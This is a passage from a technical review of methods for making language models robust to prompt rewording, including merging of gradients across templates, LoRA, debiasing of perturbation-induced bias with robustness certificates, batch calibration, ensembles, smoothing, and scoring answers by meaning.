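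Instead of trimming, Prompt-DARE drops each entry with a probability of 20% and multiplies the others by 1.25, which preserves the expected value of each wording's gradient. The expected value of the merged result still changes, because the vote depends on which entries remain. In the example, the merged value is usually positive but is negative in about 29% of draws.

Sadrieh illustrates the effect of Prompt-TIES with the six COPA items on which Llama3.2-1B's answers varied most between templates after ordinary multi-template training. After Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under all seven templates on four of the six items, and three of those four answers were right. Correct answers across all six items rose from 20 to 29 out of 42. This example overstates the method's benefit, because the items were chosen for the first model's inconsistency, and almost any other model would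 answer them more consistently.

### Why LoRA may defeat merging

In the full comparison, merging roughly halved local variance on the two small models that Sadrieh fully fine-tuned, but it had no such advantage on the two larger models trained with LoRA. Conflict between the updates from different wordings was no lower with LoRA. On Llama3.1-8B, these updates conflicted on about 64% of the trained parameters, and averaging them lost 17.5% of their magnitude.

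The trouble may be that the numbers in LoRA's matrices $B$ and $A$ have no fixed meaning, because only the product $BA$ affects the model. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $R$,

$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

so the model computes exactly the same thing with $BR$ and $R^{-1}A$ as with $B$ and $A$. The gradients of the individual numbers do change, however, and with them the outcome of the vote.

Suppose the rank is 2 and two wordings have gradients of (0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, −0.1) for one row of $B$. Their signs conflict on the second number, so merging without trimming gives (0.6, 0.2), while the plain mean is (0.6, 0.05). If $R$ turns the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradients become (0.57, −0.28) and (0.35, −0.49). The signs then agree on both numbers, so merging returns the plain mean. Whether the wordings conflict therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Full fine-tuning leaves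 no such choice, because changing any entry of $W$ changes what the layer computes.

Each vote also affects more weights under LoRA, because a single entry of $B$ affects a whole row of the correction to $W$, which has 4,096 entries in the attention matrices discussed earlier. Two wordings may agree on some of those entries and disagree on others, but merging has to make a single choice for all of them.

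Sadrieh's own explanation draws on KnOTS, a method for merging LoRA models. Separately trained LoRA models make their corrections in different subspaces, and KnOTS brings these corrections into a common subspace before merging the models. The comparison is imperfect because all wordings in a training step share the same $B$ and $A$. The arbitrary axes can't be the full explanation either, because AdamW also works on one number at a time and trains LoRA models well.

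LoRA may not be the cause, because the larger models' answers varied far less across wordings under every training method, which left merging less to improve. Training Llama3.2-1B with LoRA and repeating the comparison would distinguish between the two explanations and require much less compute than fully fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model.

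## The case for correcting the average shift directly

The methods described so far change a model through many small training steps. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, propose a shortcut. They argue that random changes to a prompt do more than scatter a model's internal values around their usual positions. The changes also move those values in a consistent direction, so a developer can estimate the average movement and subtract it. This takes no gradient training and, in the main version of the method, no right answers. (The first author, Qinghua Zhou, is not the Zhou who proposed swarm distillation.)

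In the paper, the average shift is called "perturbation-induced bias" and removing it is called "debiasing". Bias here means systematic error, as in statistics, not social prejudice.

### The average shift and its bound

Let $x$ be the vector that a prompt produces at some point in the network, and let $M_i(x)$ be one number that the network computes from it, such as the logit of the answer "A". A random change to the prompt turns $x$ into $x + \delta x$. The resulting shift in the number is

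$$f_i(x, \delta x) = M_i(x + \delta x) - M_i(x)$$

The perturbation-induced bias at $x$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\delta x}[f_i(x,\delta x)]$, the average shift over all possible random changes to the prompt $x$.

The upward and downward shifts that rewording causes in a model's internal values often don't cancel out, partly because neural networks are nonlinear. For example, some units output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. If such a unit's input is 0 and a random change moves it up or down by 1 with equal probability, the input doesn't change on average, but the output is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so it rises by 0.5 on average. Zhou and colleagues measured the shifts in the 4,096 values that Llama-3.1-8B passes to its final layer on one task, and the average shift was not zero for a large share of those values.

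The average shift differs from prompt to prompt. For a set $S$ of $m$ prompts, the bound $C_i$ covers the largest one in either direction:

$$\sup_{x \in S} \big|\mathbb{E}_{\delta x}[f_i(x,\delta x)]\big| \le C_i$$

### Two robustness radii

The robustness radius $\epsilon_i$ is a limit on how far the value may move. With probability at least $1 - \phi_i$, a random change moves $M_i$ by no more than $\epsilon_i$ on any of the $m$ prompts. A smaller radius is therefore better, which is the reverse of the usual convention in work on robustness. There are two formulas for it:

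$$\epsilon_i = C_i + c\,\gamma_i\sqrt{2n\ln\frac{2m}{\phi_i}} \qquad\qquad \epsilon_i = C_i + \sqrt{\frac{V_i\,m}{\phi_i}}$$

The first, the Lipschitz form, assumes that the $n$ coordinates of $\delta x$ vary independently and that each stays between $-c$ and $c$. Moving the input by some distance changes $M_i$ by at most that distance times the Lipschitz constant $\gamma_i$. The second, the variance form, uses an upper bound $V_i$ on the variance of the shift for any prompt in the set. It makes no assumption about the coordinates, which suits language models better because a typo moves many coordinates of a hidden state together.

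The proof separates the average shift from the scatter around it. By the triangle inequality, the size of a shift is at most the size of the average shift plus the distance from that average:

$$|f_i| \le \big|\mathbb{E}[f_i]\big| + \big|f_i - \mathbb{E}[f_i]\big|$$

The first part never exceeds $C_i$. For the second, changing one coordinate of $\delta x$ can change $f_i$ by at most $2c\gamma_i$, and McDiarmid's inequality turns this into a limit on the probability of a large deviation $\xi$:

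$$P\big(|f_i - \mathbb{E}[f_i]| \ge \xi\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{\xi^2}{2n(c\gamma_i)^2}\right)$$

The variance form uses Chebyshev's inequality instead, which gives a limit of $V_i/\xi^2$. Multiplying either limit by $m$ covers all the prompts at once. Setting the product equal to $\phi_i$ and solving for $\xi$ gives the second term of each formula.

Older approaches to robustness focus on the second term, for example by training a network to have a small Lipschitz constant. That may not be enough, because the radius can't fall below $C_i$ even if the scatter shrinks to zero.

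### What subtracting a constant can do

The simplest correction replaces $M_i(x)$ with $M_i(x) - b_i$, where $b_i$ is the same for every prompt. Suppose three prompts have average shifts of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4, so $C_i$ is 1.4. The best $b_i$ is 1.1, the midpoint of the smallest and largest shifts. It leaves average shifts of −0.3, −0.1 and 0.3, so the worst falls from 1.4 to 0.3. If the shifts also scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1 and $\phi_i$ is 0.05, the variance form gives a radius of 2.17 before the correction and 1.07 after it.

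If two prompts have average shifts of −1 and +1, their midpoint is 0, and correcting both by any other constant makes one of them worse. A constant correction helps only to the extent that the shifts tend to be in the same direction.

Even then, it doesn't bring a model's answers to clean and altered prompts any closer together. A deployed model can't tell which prompts someone has altered, so the correction applies to all of them, and it cancels out of the comparison:

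$$\big(M_i(x+\delta x) - b_i\big) - \big(M_i(x) - b_i\big) = M_i(x + \delta x) - M_i(x)$$

The theorem in the paper gives a smaller radius only because it compares the corrected output for the altered prompt with the uncorrected output for the clean one. In practice, subtracting the constant $b_i$ moves the decision threshold. A model that chose one answer whenever $M_i$ was above 0 now chooses it whenever $M_i$ is above $b_i$.

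The table applies the constant of 1.1 to three invented questions with the average shifts above. A positive output means one answer, and a negative output means the other.

| Right sign | Clean | Altered | Clean, corrected | Altered, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | −2.0 | −1.2 | −3.1 | −2.3 |
| negative | −0.6 | +0.4 (wrong) | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| positive | +0.7 | +2.1 | −0.4 (wrong) | +1.0 |

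With the correction, the model answers the altered version of the second question correctly but gets the clean version of the third wrong. Accuracy on altered prompts rises from two out of three to three out of three, and accuracy on clean prompts falls by the same amount.

If a question with a positive right answer shifts by −1 and one with a negative right answer shifts by +1, both move towards the threshold, and no new threshold can compensate for both shifts. If the signs are reversed, both move away from the threshold, which makes the model more robust. Zhou and colleagues found tasks of all these types.

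Constant corrections were tried on 23 combinations of a model, a two-option task and a type of prompt change. Only seven had constants that did well on the training data by both radii and by accuracy on altered prompts. In these seven, accuracy on altered test prompts changed by between −1.1 and +12.8 points, and accuracy on clean ones by between −10.1 and +2.7. Llama gained 11.1 points on altered prompts in a task about keeping a short story consistent but lost 10.1 on clean ones. The search used accuracy to choose the constant, so this version needs correct answers, unlike the midpoint rule.

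The reported changes in the radii are hard to reconcile with the formulas. These tests used 70 prompts and $\phi_i = 0.05$, which makes the second term of the variance form 37 standard deviations. A constant correction can't reduce that term, so the average shift would have to exceed 42 standard deviations for the whole radius to shrink by 53%, the figure reported for Llama on the story task. A shift that regular is implausible, so the changes in accuracy are better evidence.

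### A correction that depends on the prompt

The main version of the method predicts the shift from the prompt itself:

$$M_i^*(x) = M_i(x) - b_i(x) \qquad\qquad b_i(x) = w_i \cdot \psi(x) + \beta_i$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state just before the logits, $\psi(x)$ is the same vector with a 1 added at the end, $w_i$ is a list of weights and $\beta_i$ is a constant. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean version of each training prompt and on many altered versions.
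2. Record the hidden state for every altered version, and how far each answer's logit has moved from its value on the clean version.
3. Fit weights that predict the movement from the hidden state.
4. Set $\beta_i$ to the midpoint of the largest and smallest remaining errors, which is the midpoint rule again.

The third step is a ridge regression, an ordinary least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights:

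$$\min_W \;\lVert \Psi W - F \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad W = (\Psi^\top \Psi + \lambda I)^{-1}\Psi^\top F$$

Each row of $\Psi$ holds $\psi$ for one altered prompt, and the same row of $F$ holds the shifts in that prompt's logits. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For format changes, 100 training questions, each in 100 formats, make 10,000 rows. The formula on the right gives the answer in one calculation.

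Because the correction is linear, an engineer can subtract its weights from those of the logit layer without slowing the model. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, this changes about 4,100 parameters per possible answer.

This regression does more than correct the average shift. It trains a new final layer to reproduce, from an altered prompt, what the model would have computed from the clean one. The fit minimizes the squared difference between the corrected logit on the altered prompt and the original logit on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues' consistency training has the same aim but uses gradient descent on whole answers. When the model gets the clean question wrong, both methods train it to repeat the mistake.

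Unlike a constant correction, the regression can cancel part of the variation in the shift as well as its average, if the hidden state contains information about how an alteration has affected it. It can also apply a large correction to altered prompts and a small one to clean prompts. On the story task with format changes, the regression raised Llama's accuracy on altered prompts by 16.9 points and lowered it on clean prompts by 1.9. The constant correction raised accuracy on altered prompts by 11.1 points and lowered it on clean prompts by 10.1.

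Nothing in the regression asks for a small correction on clean prompts, however, because every row of $\Psi$ comes from an altered one. Zhou and colleagues therefore offer an extra penalty:

$$\min_W \;\lVert \Psi W - F \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert \Psi_c W \rVert^2$$

The rows of $\Psi_c$ come from clean prompts, so $\Psi_c W$ is the correction those prompts would receive. A positive $\alpha$ pushes this correction towards zero, while a negative $\alpha$ pushes it away from zero, which can help if the correction needs the same features that clean prompts rely on.

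No single value of $\alpha$ worked best on every task in the Qwen tests. On the story-completion task, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.05 removed a 3.8-point loss on clean prompts and kept the full 29.3-point gain on altered ones. On the consistency task, a 2.8-point loss on clean prompts persisted at every positive value and disappeared only at −0.05 and −0.1. On the task of choosing a story's ending, −0.05 raised accuracy on clean prompts by 10 points, while −0.01 lowered it by 33. Some of this variation must be noise, because the tests used only about 30 questions per task, so each question was worth roughly three points.

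### How much accuracy came back

The main experiments used the base versions (without instruction tuning) of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B. The tasks came from Natural Instructions, a large public collection, and followed the selection in *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025). In every task, the first token the model writes determines its answer.

Zhou and colleagues then kept only the combinations of model and task in which the model scored at least 70% on the clean prompts and the changes lowered its score by more than 1%. Nine tasks passed for at least one model, which left 19 combinations for format changes and 16 for text changes. The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each possible answer so that common answers don't dominate.

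The format changes were the kind Sclar and colleagues studied. The text changes inserted invisible characters, markup or keyboard typos. Each task had 200 questions with 200 altered versions of each, split into 50% for fitting the correction, 35% for testing and 15% held out. Formats in the test set did not appear in the training set.

Some of the initial accuracy losses were large. On QASC, where a model answers multiple-choice questions from two given facts, format changes lowered Llama's accuracy by 55 points. The correction recovered 30.6 of those points but lowered accuracy on clean prompts by 4.

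The table gives two summaries of the recovery. The first, which is the paper's own, averages the percentage of lost accuracy recovered on each task. The second divides the total points recovered across the tasks by the total points lost.

| Model and change | Tasks | Mean share recovered (standard deviation) | Points recovered as a share of points lost | Relative change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
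| Qwen, format | 5 | 93.4% (6.1) | 94% | −2.9% |
| Olmo, format | 8 | 67.8% (42.6) | 69% | −3.7% |
| Llama, format | 6 | 20.1% (96.6) | 61% | −4.9% |
| Qwen, text | 3 | 55.2% (67.1) | 93% | −1.1% |
| Olmo, text | 7 | 51.1% (31.1) | 49% | −12.8% |
| Llama, text | 6 | 66.4% (30.6) | 63% | −16.4% |

A single task, which sorts sentences by type of stereotype, pulls Llama's mean for format changes down to 20.1%. Format changes lowered the model's accuracy on that task by only 2.3 points, and the correction lowered it by another 3.9, which counts as a recovery of −169.6%. Without that task, the mean is 58%. Division by a very small number also distorts Qwen's mean for text changes. The second summary avoids this problem, and by that measure the correction restored between about half and nearly all of the lost accuracy.

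The correction did not help on every task. On the consistency task, Olmo lost 1.3 points on altered prompts and 9.6 on clean ones after the correction for format changes. The clean losses were largest with the correction for text changes. On QASC, Llama lost 36.3 points of accuracy on clean prompts and gained only 2.3 on altered ones. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on what share of the prompts a model receives are altered, but no plausible share would justify Llama's loss on QASC.

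The filters matter even more to how well these results generalize. An appendix lists the effects of format changes and the correction on 24 tasks for Llama, only six of which are in the main results. On those six, the correction raised accuracy on altered prompts by an average of 13.9 points. On the other 18, it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points on altered prompts and 2.2 points on unaltered ones. Nearly all of the 1.4-point drop comes from one task, without which the average change on altered prompts is zero. On eight of the 24 tasks, the format changes had raised accuracy before any correction, so there was no loss to repair.

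A developer therefore has to check whether rewording lowers the model's accuracy on the task before correcting for it. This check requires some labelled examples, even though fitting the correction does not.

The experiments also lack a direct comparison with the closest alternatives, batch calibration and self-denoising. Batch calibration subtracts an average from the answers' log-probabilities while the model is in use, and self-denoising first has a model clean up the prompt. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) reports that self-denoising did better on average than the other methods it tested, including ensembling and aligning representations.

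### Certificates before and after debiasing

A robustness radius limits how far a logit moves, but a user cares whether the answer stays right. Zhou and colleagues therefore also certify individual questions. Let $\rho$ be the margin, the distance from a question's hidden state to the nearest boundary where a wrong answer takes over, counted as negative if the answer is already wrong. Random changes shift the margin by $\mu$ on average. The question earns a certificate if

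$$\rho + \mu \ge \xi$$

where $\xi$ allows for the scatter around the average. A certified question should get the right answer on at least 90% of its altered versions.

With Chebyshev's inequality, the required level $\xi$ is 3.16 standard deviations of the shift. If a question has a margin of 2.0, an average shift of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its margin plus the average shift is 1.2. This is below the required 1.58, so the question fails. If debiasing removes the average shift, the sum rises to 2.0 and the question passes. The paper also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only the range of the shifts but is stricter.

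The next table shows the average percentage of questions certified before and after the input-dependent correction. The last column extends the Chebyshev result to new questions from the same task, giving a guaranteed minimum share of right answers on altered prompts.

| Model and change | Certified, Chebyshev | Certified, Hoeffding | Guarantee for new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, format | 9.4 → 55.7 | 0 → 27.4 | 2.0 → 37.9 |
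| Olmo, format | 8.9 → 36.4 | 3.9 → 17.0 | 3.7 → 22.9 |
| Llama, format | 7.9 → 17.4 | 0 → 6.9 | 0.4 → 8.4 |
| Qwen, text | 32.4 → 63.8 | 12.4 → 31.0 | 19.0 → 42.8 |
| Olmo, text | 8.8 → 13.5 | 2.7 → 1.6 | 3.0 → 4.6 |
| Llama, text | 20.7 → 29.5 | 4.8 → 6.2 | 9.2 → 15.8 |

Testing supported the certificates. After debiasing, models scored at least 91.9% on altered versions of the certified questions in every task, and usually close to 100%. They also did well on altered versions of many uncertified questions. On QASC with format changes, only 2.9% of the questions were certified for the corrected Qwen, yet it scored 97.8% on altered versions of the rest.

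The correction can also raise accuracy while lowering the certified share. In the task of choosing a story's ending, it raised Llama's accuracy on altered prompts by 25.1 points, but the certified share fell from 18.6% to 2.9% because fewer answers were far enough from the boundary relative to the remaining scatter.

The guarantees for new questions are low partly because of the small samples. If a share $s/m$ of $m$ questions is certified, the guarantee at 95% confidence is

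$$0.9\left(\frac{s}{m} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2m}}\right)$$

When Qwen chose titles for stories in altered formats, 94.3% of the 70 test questions were certified after debiasing. That gives a guarantee of 70%, although the model scored 100% on held-out questions. Even if all 70 had been certified, the guarantee would have been only 75%.

The Hoeffding certificates are stricter than they need to be. They assume that the shift in the margin stays within a known range, apart from rare exceptions. If the margin is positive even at the most harmful end of that range, the answer is right except in those rare cases, and Hoeffding's inequality isn't needed. Hoeffding's condition for a 10% failure rate requires a larger margin than this check does, by more than half the width of the range. The check would therefore certify every question that Hoeffding's condition does, and probably others.

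These certificates rely on ranges estimated from half of the altered prompts, and they cover only changes that come from the same random process, not wordings that someone has chosen because they are harmful. In tasks with more than two options, computing a certificate also requires the right answers, although debiasing does not. Their advantage is that they add no computation when the model is used, while randomised smoothing has to run the model many times for each prompt.

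### Adding LoRA

When correct answers are available, LoRA can also correct the shift. Zhou and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for a single weight matrix in layer 8 of Qwen, using labelled prompts in clean and altered formats, and then fitted the ridge regression to the adapted model. They report that LoRA alone was effective and that the regression could raise certification rates further. Fitting the regression second makes sense because it then measures the shift that remains after LoRA training.

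A much larger test was less successful. Seleznyov and colleagues used LoRA to train eight models on varied formats across 52 tasks, and compared the results with ordinary prompting that included two worked examples. Accuracy rose considerably, but its spread across formats narrowed significantly for only one model. The spread widened for another model and did not change significantly for the other six. Adding the Jensen–Shannon consistency loss of Qiang and colleagues produced a wider spread and lower accuracy than LoRA alone.

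The studies measure success differently. A model can become more accurate in every format, and so receive more certificates, while the gap between its best and worst formats stays the same. If that is what LoRA does, a correction aimed at the shift between formats would complement it. The evidence for combining the two comes from one model and one type of change.

### Corrections in the middle of the network

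Correcting the logits of a few possible answers does not help when a model has to write free text, so for that case Zhou and colleagues correct a hidden state in an earlier layer. They compare the hidden states of the last prompt token for clean and altered prompts and subtract the mean difference. A principal component analysis then finds the directions in which the states vary most. A regression predicts the shift along the first of these directions, which is the only one the method corrects.

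The test used Qwen with text changes only. It covered short factual questions (Natural Questions and TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM-8K) and summarization (XSum). Each task supplied 275 examples with 100 alterations. The table shows the percentage of lost performance recovered by applying the correction at different depths.

| | Natural Questions | GSM-8K | TriviaQA | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
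| Points lost to the changes | 9.5 | 34.3 | 35.9 | 8.9 |
| Layer 0 | 104.5% | 63.3% | 87.5% | 123.1% |
| Layer 8 | 105.5% | 68.8% | 83.4% | 111.8% |
| Layer 16 | 79.6% | 59.4% | 58.4% | 56.0% |
| Layer 32 | −31.4% | −79.5% | −33.7% | −125.9% |

Correcting an early layer restored most of the lost performance, but correcting layer 32 lowered performance on every task. On GSM-8K, the text changes had already lowered the score by 34 points, and correcting layer 32 lowered it by about another 27.

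Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, offer a possible explanation. They gave models the same texts under two different instructions, such as asking about a story's topic and then its emotion, and looked for the simplest map from one set of hidden states to the other. A constant shift explained more of the change than any other component and dominated in the early layers. Rotations, stretching and mixing between dimensions contributed more in the middle and late layers and peaked at the end. If typos and stray characters behave like a change of instruction, a correction along one direction would suit the early layers but miss much of the change in later ones.

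Depth can't be the whole explanation, because the correction to the logits comes even later and works well. But that correction uses the full hidden state and changes only the scores of the possible answers. Near the end of the network, the direction in which hidden states vary most may well encode the word the model is about to write, so changing it would do damage however the prompt was worded. Correcting more directions at layer 32, or a single random direction, would help distinguish these explanations.

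The recoveries above 100% are suspicious for a different reason. The corrected model did better on altered prompts than the original did on clean ones, so the correction did something besides undoing the damage. The three question-answering tasks use exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for a right answer in an unexpected form, and base models often add unneeded text. The correction may partly teach the model to answer in the expected form, as ordinary fine-tuning does. Measuring how the correction changes scores on clean prompts would show how much of the recovery comes from this. The paper describes its evidence on generation as preliminary.

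### Why paraphrases may be harder

Every change in these experiments leaves the words of the prompt in place, or at least recognisable. None is a paraphrase, although the paper describes its subject as prompts that are "semantically similar but textually different". The method is therefore untested on real rewording.

The correction may well transfer poorly across types of rewrite, because subtracting an average works only if different rewrites cause shifts in similar directions. If many shifts have the same length and the average cosine between them is $c$, subtracting their mean removes a share $c$ of their total squared length. Xie and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.22 across types of rewrite, at which a constant correction would remove only 22%. This is a rough indication, because their figure concerns embeddings of whole instructions rather than the logits of an answer, and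 a correction that depends on the prompt could do better than a constant one.

Zhou and colleagues tried to explain why random disturbances did so much harm in their tasks, when in theory such disturbances should mostly cancel out in a space with many dimensions. They found that the hidden states in each task varied mainly along four or five directions. They expect debiasing to work best in such simple settings, which may not include open-ended requests in varied wording.

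There is some evidence that changes larger than a typo can also have a regular effect. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reports that repeating a prompt, or asking for step-by-step reasoning, shifted models' log-likelihoods systematically, and that making both changes shifted them by roughly the sum of the two separate shifts. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that their maps between instructions stayed largely stable when they reworded the target instruction. But each of these changes is a single, well-defined operation, whereas paraphrasing covers many different ones, and their average effect may be close to zero even when each one changes the answer substantially.

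A researcher could settle the question without training any model by gradient descent. Sadrieh's collection already contains many human-written templates for each task, so the researcher could fit the regression on half of them and measure the recovery on the rest.

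## The case for leaving the weights alone

Debiasing changes far fewer weights than fine-tuning does, but some argue that developers don't need to change any. A correction applied when the model answers takes little compute and may work as well as training. Some of the instability may come from how researchers score answers, and larger models with ordinary instruction tuning may show little of it.

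### Subtracting a format's average effect

Batch calibration applies to classification, where the model picks from a fixed list of answers. A prompt can favour one answer whatever the question is. The method estimates this preference from a batch of $B$ unlabelled questions and subtracts it from each answer's log-probability:

$$\hat y_i = \arg\max_y \Big[\log p(y \mid x_i, C) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \log p(y \mid x_b, C)\Big]$$

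Here $x_i$ is the question and $C$ is everything else in the prompt, including its format. Suppose a format adds a fixed amount $a_C(y)$ to the score $s(y,x)$ of answer $y$ on every question:

$$\log p(y \mid x, C) = s(y,x) + a_C(y) - z(x,C)$$

The term $z$ makes the probabilities sum to one and is the same for all answers, so it doesn't affect which answer scores highest. The batch average also contains $a_C(y)$, so subtracting the average removes that term completely. Constant debiasing, which Zhou and colleagues present as a similar correction made in the weights, can't remove $a_C(y)$ completely because it subtracts the same number in every format.

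Computing a separate average for each format requires a batch of questions in that format. A company that runs thousands of reviews through one template has such a batch, but a chat service doesn't, because each user words the request differently. Averaging over mixed wordings just gives another constant, which is the same for every wording.

Batch calibration also relies on the right answers being fairly evenly distributed. Suppose a model's log-odds for "yes" are +2 when the answer is yes and −2 when it is no. If 90% of the answers are yes, the average is +1.6, and batch calibration subtracts it even though the model had no bias. A correct but less certain "yes" at +1 then drops to −0.6 and becomes a wrong "no".

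### Combining several runs

A template ensemble asks the same question in $N$ formats and averages the probabilities:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, f_i)$$

One bad format can lower the average enough to change the ensemble's answer. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.6 in four formats and 0.05 in a fifth, the average is 0.49 and the ensemble gets the question wrong. A majority vote over the same five formats gets it right.

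Randomised smoothing also votes, but its purpose is a guarantee. It makes many randomly altered copies $x'$ of a prompt, for instance by masking words, and returns the answer that the model $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_y P_{x'}\big(f(x') = y\big)$$

Similar prompts produce many of the same masked copies, which limits how much the vote can differ between them. Suppose the method masks each word independently with probability $q$, and someone replaces $k$ words of the prompt. The mask covers all the replaced words with probability $q^k$, in which case the original and reworded prompts produce the same copy. An answer's share of the vote can therefore change by at most $1 - q^k$, so an answer with a share above $\frac{1}{2} + (1 - q^k)$ is certain to still win.

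With 90% of the words masked, the required share is 60% for one replaced word and 91% for five. For seven it would exceed 100%, so no guarantee is possible. This simple certificate covers small edits but not a full paraphrase, and the model must answer from a tenth of the prompt.

The vote in smoothing has the same effect as training on majority answers. It helps on questions the model usually gets right when the prompt is altered, and makes errors more consistent on those it usually gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the limit when they object that smoothing can only be as accurate as the original model is on altered prompts.

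### Worked examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question to show the model what kind of answer to give. Unlike calibration and voting, it also works for free text. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) used the four models from Sadrieh's earlier thesis to compare few-shot prompting with training. They gave the untuned models four examples from the test dataset, written in the same template as the question. The trained models were given no examples in the prompt and had learned from 48 datasets covering other tasks.

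The scores below use Rouge-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's word sequence appears in the model's reply, with 100 for perfect overlap. "Many templates" means training on a random mix of all templates.

| Model | Few-shot, average / worst template | Trained on one template | Trained on many templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.7 / 29.6 | 51.4 / 30.8 | 55.4 / 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.0 / 46.9 | 63.4 / 41.6 | 66.8 / 48.5 |
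| Llama3.2-1B | 19.2 / 5.6 | 47.9 / 21.0 | 53.1 / 31.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 37.5 / 21.1 | 63.9 / 51.9 | 64.2 / 45.8 |

Few-shot prompting competes with training only on Qwen3-8B, which was by far the best of the untuned models. There it beat single-template training on both scores and came within two points of training on many templates. Its worst-template score was also slightly higher than those of two other multi-template schedules in the study, which scored 46.2 and 46.7.

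The low Llama scores are weaker evidence against few-shot prompting than they seem, because these were base models that largely failed to follow the prompt's format. A developer who wants to leave the weights alone would normally start from the maker's instruction-tuned version, which the comparison doesn't include. The trained models were also still sensitive to wording. Averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst templates was 40% to 57% of the average score, depending on the training method.

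### A comparison over 52 tasks

The best evidence for correcting answers instead of weights comes from Seleznyov and colleagues, who tested the main methods under the same conditions. They ran eight open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with one to nine billion parameters, on 19 multiple-choice and 33 classification tasks with up to 1,000 test examples each. Their baseline was a prompt with two worked examples. For each task they measured the spread in accuracy over ten prompt formats, then tested whether each method's spread differed significantly from the baseline's across all the tasks.

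Batch calibration narrowed the spread significantly on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all eight, with almost no extra computation. Template ensembles with five formats narrowed the spread on four models but lowered accuracy, which the researchers traced to individual formats that did badly. LoRA training on varied formats narrowed the spread on only one model.

However, LoRA was by far the most accurate method. The next table gives each method's average rank by Matthews correlation, a measure of classification quality that remains informative when one answer is much more common than the others. The remaining method, sensitivity-aware decoding, penalises answers whose probability fluctuates when random tokens replace 15% of the prompt.

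| Method | Rank, original tasks | Rank, one answer makes up 90% |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with varied formats | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Batch calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Two worked examples only | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Template ensemble | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The second column shows results after Seleznyov and colleagues removed examples from each task until one answer accounted for 90% of those left. Batch calibration then scored below the plain baseline, as expected from the log-odds example. LoRA kept its place in the ranking of methods, but its scores also fell.

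They also tested LoRA under two other shifts. When the test formats combined familiar separators, spacing and casing in new ways, accuracy and spread hardly changed. This is weak evidence of generalization, because training had added little robustness to lose. The second test replaced the training data with about 50,000 short-answer examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a general instruction collection. Accuracy then fell below that of the untrained models given two worked examples. LoRA's lead in accuracy thus depended largely on labelled examples from the same tasks.

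### What the cheap corrections can't reach

Defenders of training reply that every inference-time method requires repeated work. Sadrieh points out that calibration needs new estimates for each setting, prompt search starts over with each task, and ensembles multiply the number of runs. The model's sensitivity to rewording also returns when the correction is switched off. This objection is strong against ensembles and smoothing but weak against batch calibration, which adds almost no computation.

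A more serious limitation of batch calibration is that it needs a fixed list of answers and access to their probabilities. It can't help with a summary or an email, and the probabilities are not available from many commercial models. A majority vote needs only the answers, so Seleznyov and colleagues used one for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. It reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, and by at least 44% in nine of them. But voting works only if answers can match, which also excludes most free text.

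Batch calibration also doesn't correct a format's effects on particular questions. Sadrieh's interaction fraction of 54% suggests that these effects could be large. Some of that interaction may come from a bias toward one answer, which turns some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. Calibration would remove that share, and measuring local variance before and after calibration would show how much interaction remains.

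### Marking answers by meaning

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work to scoring that marks correct replies wrong because of their form. The study ran seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with twelve templates each, paraphrased by GPT-4o, and scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method compared the probabilities of the answer options or used fixed rules to extract an answer from the text. In the second method, Gemini 2.0 Flash read the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and judged whether the two answers meant the same thing.

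Under conventional marking, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points and average accuracy was about 90%. The paper gives the judged range as 17 points, but this should probably be 1.7, since twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't span more than about 2.5 points. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead gave nearly the same result for Gemma-2-9B.

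Model rankings also became steadier. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under both templates. Each row compares the same models under both kinds of marking.

| Benchmark | Conventional marking | Judged by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
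| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The paper reports higher headline figures for the first three benchmarks, at 0.90 or more, because it adds three stronger commercial models to the judged column only. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the order of the four open models still changed considerably. The conventional marking for MATH recognises equivalent mathematical expressions and was as stable as the judge, so the fault lies in rigid rules, not in automatic marking as such.

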